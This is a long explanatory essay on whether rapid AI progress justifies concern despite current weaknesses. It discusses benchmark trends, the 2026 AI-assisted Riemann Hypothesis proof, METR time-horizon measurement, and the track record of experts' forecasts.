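# Do rapid gains in AI justify concern while today's systems still have serious weaknesses?

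## What is the disagreement about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly over the past decade, and the people who study them disagree about how worried anyone should be, partly because the systems are so uneven. The same system can solve a problem in research mathematics and then fail at a task that needs only ordinary judgement. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, attributes this unevenness to training. Developers train a language model on the questions people commonly ask, but the possible questions are endless, and when a user asks a rare one, a system that seemed "amazingly smart suddenly looks totally stupid". Currin (2024) reports in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* that LeCun described the same gap in a 2024 lecture,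 where he said that language models can pass the bar exam but still cannot do simple practical things that a child can do.

People draw opposite conclusions from this mixture of rapid gains and serious weaknesses. Some infer from the weaknesses that the danger is limited. Others look at how fast the weaknesses have been shrinking and conclude that today's are a poor guide to systems a year or two away.

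Both sides use a few technical terms. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date. An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers can easily turn a model into an agent. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, pointed out that GPT-4, OpenAI's frontier model of that year, was not autonomous, yet developers soon had it browsing the web and running chemistry experiments. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. The term excludes harms such as biased parole decisions, to which AI systems already contribute.

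### The two arguments

The argument from present weakness runs like this:

1. Current AI systems cannot do X.
2. A catastrophe would require a system that can do X.
3. AI systems will go on lacking X for as long as matters.

So the risk from AI is limited.

X varies with the speaker. It might be long-term planning or understanding the physical world. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, comes very close to this form, with AI research as X. Its first premise is that there is "not a shred of evidence" that "today's glitchy AI agents" can do AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. The second is that superintelligence would come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds it up further. To support the third, the commentary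 argues that exponential growth in a finite system has to stop somewhere, and cites signs that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. It concludes that there is "still plenty of time".

The first of those premises describes the agents of mid-2025 and needs to be rechecked with each new generation. The third is based partly on a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The question covered only current approaches, and developers change their approaches, so the result supports a forecast of continued weakness only if the replacements are also slow to arrive.

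The argument from the trend has four premises:

1. AI capability has risen fast.
2. The rise will probably continue long enough to matter.
3. More capable systems can do more harm.
4. Safeguards take time to build and put in place.

So there is reason to be concerned about future systems now.

Bengio and colleagues recall that GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten in 2019, while the systems of four years later could write software and produce photorealistic images on demand. They expect rapid progress to continue because the large technology companies had the cash to multiply the size of their latest training runs by 100 to 1,000, because AI tools were already helping to write code and design chips, and because they see no fundamental reason for progress to halt at the human level. As for harm, they say AI was getting better at hacking, social manipulation and strategic planning. On safeguards,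 they say that nobody knows how to reliably align AI behaviour with complex values, and that governments lack the institutions to prevent misuse. They add that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that for AI "decades could be too long".

Their forecast is more careful than the second premise above. They ask readers to take seriously the *possibility* that AI will outperform humans across many critical domains within this decade or the next. Whether the argument needs "probably" or only "possibly" is contentious. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a reader, DYoshida, complains about people who start by treating powerful AI as all but certain within ten years. When challenged, they say only that even a small probability of disaster deserves study, and once the challenger concedes that, they go back to talking as if powerful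 AI were certain. The complaint is fair, because the two claims support different amounts of concern and evidence for the weaker claim doesn't support the stronger one.

### Where the arguments collide

Much of the public disagreement is over claims that do not conflict. "Current systems cannot do X" and "capability has risen fast" can both be true, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge when they write that current systems "still lack important capabilities" and that nobody knows how long it will take to develop them. A new example of a chatbot's blunder therefore does not refute an argument based on the trend. A record benchmark score refutes an argument based on present weakness only if the benchmark measures X.

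The main disagreement is between the third premise of the argument from present weakness and the second premise of the argument from the trend. Both are forecasts about the same years, and both use a vague phrase ("for as long as matters", "long enough to matter") where the speaker has usually not given a number of years. For example, in *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, an AI researcher called the risk "absolutely real" but too far off to change anything at present, and thought the dangerous systems unlikely "in the foreseeable future, with the current paradigms". One commenter asked whether the foreseeable future meant 3 years, 10, 30 or 1,000, and why anyone should expect the current paradigms to last, given how much the field had changed in the previous six years. Another compared the position to going out for drinks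 on 5 March 2020, which was fine that evening but would not have been ten days later. The reply was that the same reasoning would have justified halting computer science in the 1950s.

That reply is good but incomplete. An exponential curve looks much the same from every point along it, so people can't tell from the curve alone when to start worrying. They also need some idea of how much capability is dangerous.

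Both sides could also be partly right if AI capability keeps rising in general while a particular ability stays missing. Brookings makes a similar point, noting that the newer gains had come mainly in science, mathematics, logic and coding, where developers can know the right answer in advance and train toward it. Eugene Norman, a reader of Astral Codex Ten, had also questioned extrapolating from the trend. He wrote that future climate change is more of what is already happening, whereas nothing guarantees that narrow AI, built for particular tasks, will become general. The blogger replied that the step from narrow to general is a matter of degree. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi, though it could never have learned to invent rockets, and he expected later systems to cover board games, then video games, then writing and art, then whole careers. He also admitted that motivation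 and attention might require a real change of method. So the argument from the trend works only if capability keeps rising and the rise reaches the abilities that matter.

The two sides are often answering different questions. One person asked about AI risk thinks of the models on sale today, while another thinks of models that do not exist yet. Someone can consistently believe that today's models carry little catastrophic risk and that models three years from now may carry a lot. Some people are also relaxed about AI for reasons that do not depend on its weaknesses. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, sorts opinion by how capable a person expects AI to become and how much that worries them. The most enthusiastic camp expects enormous capability and welcomes it. Those people accept the trend but do not infer that more capability means more danger, so arguments about hallucinations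 or failed puzzles do not address their view.

### Level, rate and threshold

Three quantities get mixed up in this debate, and a river in flood separates them. Suppose the water stands at 3 metres and the top of the flood wall is at 5 metres. The 3 metres is the *level*. The water is climbing 20 centimetres an hour, which is the *rate*. The 5 metres is the *threshold*, the point at which the street floods. At that rate the water reaches the top in ten hours. Now suppose a crew needs six hours to lay sandbags, which is the *lead time*. The time the crew can afford to wait is

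(threshold − level) ÷ rate − lead time = (5 − 3) ÷ 0.2 − 6 = 4 hours.

If heavier rain doubles the rate, the same calculation gives minus one hour, so the crew is already late even though the street is still dry.

Today's AI systems do have serious weaknesses, but those weaknesses don't show how fast the systems are improving. Rapid gains alone don't justify concern either, because progress may stop soon, or the systems may still be far from able to cause serious harm.

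The first premise of the argument from present weakness is about the level, the second is about the threshold, and the third amounts to the claim that the rate is too low to close the gap between them in time. The argument from the trend starts with the rate, then adds the lead time and the assumption that the threshold is somewhere above the present level. The lead time makes the forecast a reason to act now.

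The comparison with a river overstates how much anyone knows about AI. A river's height can be read from one gauge, but AI has many abilities that improve at different speeds, and nobody has measured how capable it must be to become dangerous. That threshold also differs from one danger to another. Carlini orders his worries by how good a model each would take. In his judgement, mass phishing (sending fraudulent messages on a large scale to trick people into giving up passwords or money) needed models not much better than those of March 2025. Mass surveillance probably needed slightly better ones, mass unemployment considerably better ones, and the scenarios in which AI ends human life better ones still. If that ordering is roughly right, whether current systems are too weak to be dangerous depends on which danger is meant.

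### How the two views developed

Andrew Ng made the best-known comparison on the sceptical side. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview given by February 2015, he said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a pressing problem hundreds of years from now, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now" (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, linked in Siegel, 2015). A year later, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* quoted a shorter version, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016). Ng did not object to other people starting committees on the subject, but he did not want to sit on one and thought job losses were more urgent.

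The short version leaves out Ng's reasoning. He said human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now", and his evidence was translation. English-to-Chinese systems had been trained on practically every parallel text, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that humans must learn in a very different way, and he may well have been right. But the performance gap still narrowed considerably. By 2025, Carlini guessed that a language model's output would be good enough in 95% of the cases where someone needs a translation, so even a real difference between human and machine learning turned out to be a weak basis for a forecast in centuries.

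Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, based his concern on the rate of progress. He left Google in May 2023 and explained why to The New York Times, in an interview reprinted by The San Juan Daily Star. He had long thought that neural networks trained on text handled language less well than people do, but larger systems changed his mind in 2022. He still considered them inferior to the brain in some ways, but ahead of it in others. He suggested comparing AI five years ago with AI now, then said to "take the difference and propagate it forwards". The next day he told the BBC that chatbots were not more intelligent than people as far as he could tell, but added, "I think they soon may be", as Fortune (2023) reported. Hinton thus agreed with the sceptics about AI's current level but was still alarmed. His remark about extending the trend, however, gives no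 reason why the next five years should resemble the last five. He and Bengio tried to provide reasons in a paper they signed later that year.

In 2024, LeCun argued that AI systems were still less intelligent than a house cat. That May, a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote that there was an urgent need to learn to control AI much smarter than humans. LeCun replied that the field should first have "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. He based the comparison on a cat's mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and capacity for planning. In October, TechSpot reported, he called the idea that AI will become smart enough to threaten humanity "complete B.S."

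LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, as he told Manyika, but he thinks this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs that nobody has yet made. He also disputes the fourth premise of the argument from the trend, the one about lead time. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him comparing work on the alignment of superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. Engineers made jets safe by building them, watching what went wrong and refining the design, and he expects AI to develop the same way, with mistakes that hurt some people but do not wipe out humanity. If he is right, early work on safeguards is mostly wasted, because nobody can make a machine safe before it has been designed. But trial and error works only if the early failures are small enough to survive and far enough apart to learn from.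 Bengio and colleagues doubt that they will be, so they want preparation "well before" the largest risks arrive.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who specialises in attacks on machine-learning systems, has changed sides in this disagreement. In 2019 he represented Google at a dinner OpenAI held to discuss the implications of GPT-2, intending to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but he now says he was "right for the wrong reasons", since the model was harmless only because it was incompetent, and the people from OpenAI had been worried about its successors. He addressed his 2025 essay, written in the week between leaving Google and joining the AI developer Anthropic, to his 2019 self.

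Carlini proposes that everyone, sceptics included, should agree that if AI keeps advancing and highly capable models arrive, things could go very badly, and some controls would then be sensible. A sceptic can agree to this without giving anything up, just as Carlini says he would happily commit to suing the government if somebody proved the earth flat, since he is sure that nobody will. But such agreement has limited value, because someone who thinks the probability of highly capable models is near zero has no reason to support safeguards today. Carlini recognised this problem. He referred readers who doubted that models would keep improving to an earlier essay, and warned that if it didn't persuade them, the rest would sound like science fiction.

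## Which weaknesses have disappeared, and which remain?

The argument from present weakness depends on AI's current weaknesses lasting. By the end of 2026, several well-known weaknesses had disappeared, some within months of first being measured, while others had hardly changed.

### Scores that rose from almost nothing

The ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles chosen to be easy for people and hard for AI models. Each task in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few coloured grids before and after an unstated rule has changed them. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In May 2025, frontier models scored about 3.0%. The results OpenAI published with its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 included a score of 95.0%.

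ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small video games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the controls and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the tests, released this version in March 2026. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reported a best score of 0.50% among frontier models. Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, reached 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

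On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation attributed the difference to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it remembers. The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike, and the 99.9% came from one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Only the lower figure is comparable with the earlier scores. But people who use a model can also choose a better harness, so the higher figure is some evidence of what the system can do in practice.

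FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between the best models. QbitAI reported all this in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores come from different versions of the set, because Epoch issued a corrected version with 43 problems in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

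The correction explains little of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that scored 5% would have solved about 9% of the answerable ones (5 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 8.6), still far below 97.6%.

### What a higher score can mean

A weakness can disappear from a test because models have become more capable in general, because a developer trained for that test, or because the test was faulty or its answers had leaked. A sceptic can reasonably ask which of these happened, since the score alone often doesn't show it.

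A developer can train for a test without cheating. The format of ARC-AGI-2 is public, so a developer can generate thousands of similar grid puzzles and train on them without ever seeing the hidden ones. Scores can depend heavily on format. Anthropic reported about 69% for Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, yet the same model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. The drop doesn't prove that anyone had trained it on grid puzzles, since the ARC-AGI-3 games require exploration as well as inference and the scoring penalises wasted moves. Still, anyone who took the 69% as a measure of skill at unfamiliar puzzles would have badly misjudged how the model would do on the next set. The later climb to 62.7% could also reflect either broader skill or training for the format, and it will be hard to tell which until someone builds a different kind of test.

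Faulty tests badly distorted measurements of AI coding ability. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real problems in open-source software, and hidden test cases are used to check each fix. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of those problems had test cases that rejected correct solutions, and that frontier models had already seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

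Leaked problems raise a model's score, and test cases that reject correct work lower it. So some of the "failures" people cited as evidence of weak coding were correct solutions that the tests rejected. About 82 problems in the audit were faulty, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that scored well above 84% may have owed part of its score to remembering the answers.

### Mathematics in 2026

Unsolved problems avoid much of this trouble because there is no known answer to leak. But claims to have solved them can still be exaggerated, as two cases from late 2025 show. OpenAI researchers presented GPT-5 as having solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis*, the model had searched the internet and reproduced solutions that other people had overlooked. Then the company Harmonic announced that its model had proved Erdős problem 124 in six hours.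 Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, replied that the model had solved the easier of two versions. He compared its difficulty to that of a mathematics competition problem and did not count it as AI independently solving a truly hard or important open problem.

Bloom's description remained accurate for about six months. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* dates the change to May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

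*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two attempts on much larger problems that came in between. In August Anthropic reported that a member of staff with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann Hypothesis. The model failed to prove it, but did prove that more than 66% of the relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis puts them, up from the previous record of about 42%. On 8 September OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had spent 88 hours producing a proof that a smooth outside force can make a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, become infinite in finite time. "The Navier–Stokes problem" usually means the version without such a force, so the result was narrower than some headlines implied. In a dispute over credit, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI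 had started its run after hearing of his own progress with Levent Alpöge on the same route, and OpenAI denied that his work with its tools had influenced the result.

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, open since 1859. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … when the real part of *s* is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers, and it equals zero at the negative even integers. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2, which would tightly constrain how the prime numbers are distributed.

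Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, instead of a conventional paper. Assessing such a proof means checking whether each step follows from the ones before it and, separately, whether the final theorem really is the Riemann Hypothesis, because a flawless proof of a slightly different statement would be worth very little.

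Two groups jointly certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November: Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the Lean language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports a shared library of formal mathematics. All 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors, and two tools confirmed that its five main theorems matched the intended statements, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. Several programs then accepted the complete proof, including some that other developers had built separately from Lean's kernel, the small piece of code that applies the rules of logic. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* explained that the programs checked an exported copy so that malicious code in the source files could not interfere.

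Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives two reasons for trusting one computer program to check another, even though this may look circular. Developers have written the proof checker's kernel in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in every version. The checker also follows fixed logical rules, unlike a language model, whose output is statistical.

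The proof is almost certainly correct, but some of the work was unfinished in the latest accounts. On 22 November a rerun through Lean's standard kernel and an end-to-end check were still running. In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the problem. The institute moved the problem from its "unsolved" list to its "active" one, according to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*, and its rules require at least two years of scrutiny after publication. The Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Understanding it may get easier, because Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*.

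According to International Business Times, Alpöge says he chose the direction and Claude then carried the technical work into mathematics he had not entirely mastered. So an expert working with AI proved the hypothesis, and nobody has shown that the AI would have proved it alone.

People disagree about how much this implies for the rest of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, called the hypothesis the warning sign that people had named in advance for dangerously capable AI. Understanding AI took seriously the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that a model able to settle the hardest problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. The evidence on other kinds of work gives that possibility some support.

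### What AI still did badly

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on the abilities that matter for automating AI research. METR had added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. MIT Technology Review made both findings public, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarised its report.

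According to the same summary, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Presumably a model can clear this bar without being useful to METR's own staff, since otherwise the two findings would conflict. The weakness therefore shrank but did not disappear. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

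In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) reached a similar result using a different method. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished papers by researchers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers read the agents' work and rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

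Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. Still, the result fits METR's, because in both cases the agents could do the technical work but experts did not want the output.

Gusev and Bernal Neira had a better experience. They gave groups of agents a short description of a field, with access to papers and computing tools, and told them to make progress without supplying any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Much of the output seemed to the two researchers to be the incremental work that fills most scientists' careers. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimated that a full review would take months, and they were assessing their own experiment. The agents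 also worked in fields where they could often test their results by proof or computation.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of current AI, thinks the main remaining weakness is reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), he objected that people were alarmed by a chart that counts a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time. An employee who got half of their assignments wrong would not keep the job for long. He also doubted that AI could watch a two-hour film that nobody had seen before and discuss the plot sensibly. Writing may be another remaining weakness. In late November, Mowshowitz, who uses these models constantly, still found them "remarkably bad" at it, though that is one reader's taste and there is no agreed way to measure writing quality.

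### Why the same system is strong and weak

The strengths listed so far all involve work that a computer can score. This matters because developers now train models with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make whatever led to high scores more likely. Repeating this over a huge number of problems can make a model very good at them. The method works best when scoring is quick, cheap and hard to fool.

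Lean meets all those conditions, since a proof either passes or fails. Software that has to pass tests comes close. Choosing a research direction meets none of them, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. According to Newsroom America, this is why reinforcement learning has helped most in coding and mathematics.

A hypothetical example shows how much accurate scoring matters. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at hard problems and 20 are right. A perfect scorer accepts only those 20, and training teaches the model to produce more like them. But a tired person or another AI model might wrongly accept 5% of the 980 bad attempts. The model would then learn from 49 bad attempts along with the 20 good ones, so about 70% of what it learns from would be wrong. Developers do train models on human opinions of their work, but a small scoring error rate does more harm when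 good work is rarer.

A reliable way to check answers also helps after training. Ten thousand agents can try different routes to a proof, and a proof checker can discard the ones that fail. Research plans have no comparable checker, so if each agent proposed one, somebody would have to read them.

LeCun's explanation, that models fail on questions too rare to have appeared in training, is compatible with this one, and neither explains every weakness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users, although code is among the easier things to check. Real tasks also differ from test questions in other ways. At work, it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well, as Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it’s getting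 harder to measure AI performance*. METR's researchers have acknowledged that their earlier tasks rarely penalised mistakes and never required working with other agents, as Witkin pointed out in *Against the METR graph*.

### How the critics' predictions turned out

Marcus has done more than most critics to make his claims testable. In May 2022 he published an open letter to Elon Musk listing five things he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029, and he offered to concede if it managed three. With about three years to go, the list stands roughly as follows.

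| What Marcus expected AI not to do by 2029 | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Very nearly overtaken |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Length overtaken, reliability not shown |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive | Plausible, with no agreed test |
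| Watch a film and say accurately what is going on | Marcus still doubted it in May 2026 |
| Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Standing |

The first entry is the most outdated, though Marcus could still win his bet. OpenAI needed only 17 hours to convert its 166-page Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and check it. Nobody has run the whole literature through a model, so this hasn't been shown to work for "arbitrary" proofs, but a critic could no longer offer it as a serious limitation. On code, a library of 17 million lines far exceeds Marcus's 10,000, but an expert directed the work, and Lean automatically rejects faulty steps, a check that ordinary software lacks.

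Marcus's best-known claim is harder to judge. In March 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and people have quoted the title against him ever since. He replies that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling, which means making the same kind of model bigger. He attributes much of the recent progress to other ingredients, such as code interpreters and programs that verify results. He may be right about how the progress was made, but that wouldn't support the argument from present weakness, because a model with a code interpreter can do as much good or harm as one that reached the same ability by scaling.

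People who were not hostile to AI also underestimated its progress. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI. Experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that another problem of similar importance would be solved by the end of 2026. Even Anthropic, which knew more than any outsider, said in August that it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic may still have been right about those methods, if the November proof used different ones. But a reader who took the statement to mean that a proof was years away would have been wrong within three months.

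The failed predictions people remember about AI's limits are probably a biased sample of its weaknesses, so they don't show that every weakness will soon disappear. A critic who wants to make a fair bet has to choose something both sides can test, and whatever is easy to test is usually easy to train on. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sees the same bias in benchmarks, which favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark them.

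A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose AI has 100 weaknesses, of which 30 are easy to test and 70 are hard to test. Over two years, 27 of the easy ones and 14 of the hard ones disappear, or 41% of the total. If critics draw four-fifths of their predictions from the easy group, 76% of the weaknesses they name will disappear. Someone who looked only at those predictions would think AI was overcoming its weaknesses almost twice as fast as it was.

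The hard-to-test weaknesses may also be shrinking, even if nobody can demonstrate it, and METR's ratings for test design suggest that one of them is. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #197* that it is a mistake to reason from a fixed list of what AI will be able to do, because some new abilities are ones that nobody had thought to list.

### Abilities that arrived late

Enthusiasts have made failed predictions too. In April 2019 Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. Driverless taxis did arrive, mostly from Waymo, a sister company of Google, but they spread city by city over many years. In 2010 the journalist Lee made a bet with a friend about driverless cars, and he won it when it came due in March 2026.

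Reliability was a large part of the problem, and demonstrations misled people because they were too short to reveal most failures. Suppose a car makes one serious mistake every 1,000 miles. A 20-mile demonstration will go perfectly about 98% of the time, but someone who drives the car 12,000 miles in a year can expect twelve serious mistakes. The car has to become thousands of times more reliable to match a careful human driver, and little of that improvement would be visible in a demonstration.

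In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, yet American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, as Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). She gave several reasons: the software often performs worse in a new hospital than in testing, insurers and regulators are reluctant to let it work unsupervised, and reading scans takes up only a minority of a radiologist's time.

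Hinton had extrapolated from one task to a whole profession. His 2023 advice to take the last five years of progress and "propagate it forwards" can lead to the same error when people use progress on tasks to forecast what will happen to jobs. However, the delays in adopting the software are a weaker guide to risk. Hospitals and regulators held it back because mistakes would hurt people, and somebody who wants to misuse an AI system won't wait for their approval.

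### When an old failure still counts

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that any limitation measured on one model is "evidence about that model on that date" and a poor guide to what AI can do now or will do later. They add that evidence of an ability does not go out of date in the same way, because later models build on that ability.

The history of the Riemann Hypothesis supports them. In its August account, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude "couldn't resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself". That was true of that model, but it was out of date by 20 November. By the same rule, the failure of Opus 4.8 in the study by Kirgis and colleagues should not count for much on its own, since Anthropic has replaced that model.

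The rule becomes much weaker when one model after another fails in the same way. Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of the chance that the next model will fail too. If something has happened on all *n* occasions so far, the formula puts the chance of it happening again at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After one failed model, that chance is 67%, not far from the 50% the formula gives with no evidence. After six failures in a row, it is 88%. The formula ignores partial progress, so it would be too pessimistic about an ability like test design, where later models came closer. It suits a weakness that has not improved over several generations, and critics would have a stronger case if they reported test results across successive models instead of publishing the latest blunder.

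The rule also fails when a new model leaves the cause of the weakness unchanged. If models judge research badly because nobody can easily score research judgement, a bigger model trained the same way may well have the same trouble, and it is worth watching whether developers find a way to score it. Similarly, if a hospital isn't allowed to let software sign a report, a new version of the software won't change that.

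Abilities also don't always carry over from one model to the next as smoothly as Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest. Mowshowitz judged in early December that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. In such cases, some model still has the older ability, but a person who assumes that the newest one does could be disappointed.

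## How is the pace of progress measured, and do the measures match real work?

To estimate how long AI's current weaknesses will last, people need to know how fast AI is improving. A single benchmark measures this poorly because it can't distinguish between models that all score near 0% or near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath even though GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

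Researchers have two main ways around this problem. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which expresses its ability as the length of a task. Epoch AI publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. To calculate it, METR first pays software engineers to attempt a set of tasks, and takes the average time of the successful attempts at each task as its length. The original 2025 suite had 170 tasks, as Witkin describes it: 66 single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven research problems that take at least eight hours. In one of the longest, the engineer writes code that matches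 up payments across time zones and currencies without counting any twice. Experts averaged 23 hours 37 minutes on it, according to *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 essay by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

METR then has a model attempt the same tasks, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to that decline:

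P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from four hours to eight.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and its odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length (β ≈ 0.69).

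| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

This model's 80% horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The gap can be much wider. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A gap that wide implies that the model's odds of success fell by only about a third with each doubling of task length. The Decoder added that older models had about the same 80% horizon, so Opus 4.5's record 50% horizon came from better results on long tasks, and it was hardly more dependable on short ones.

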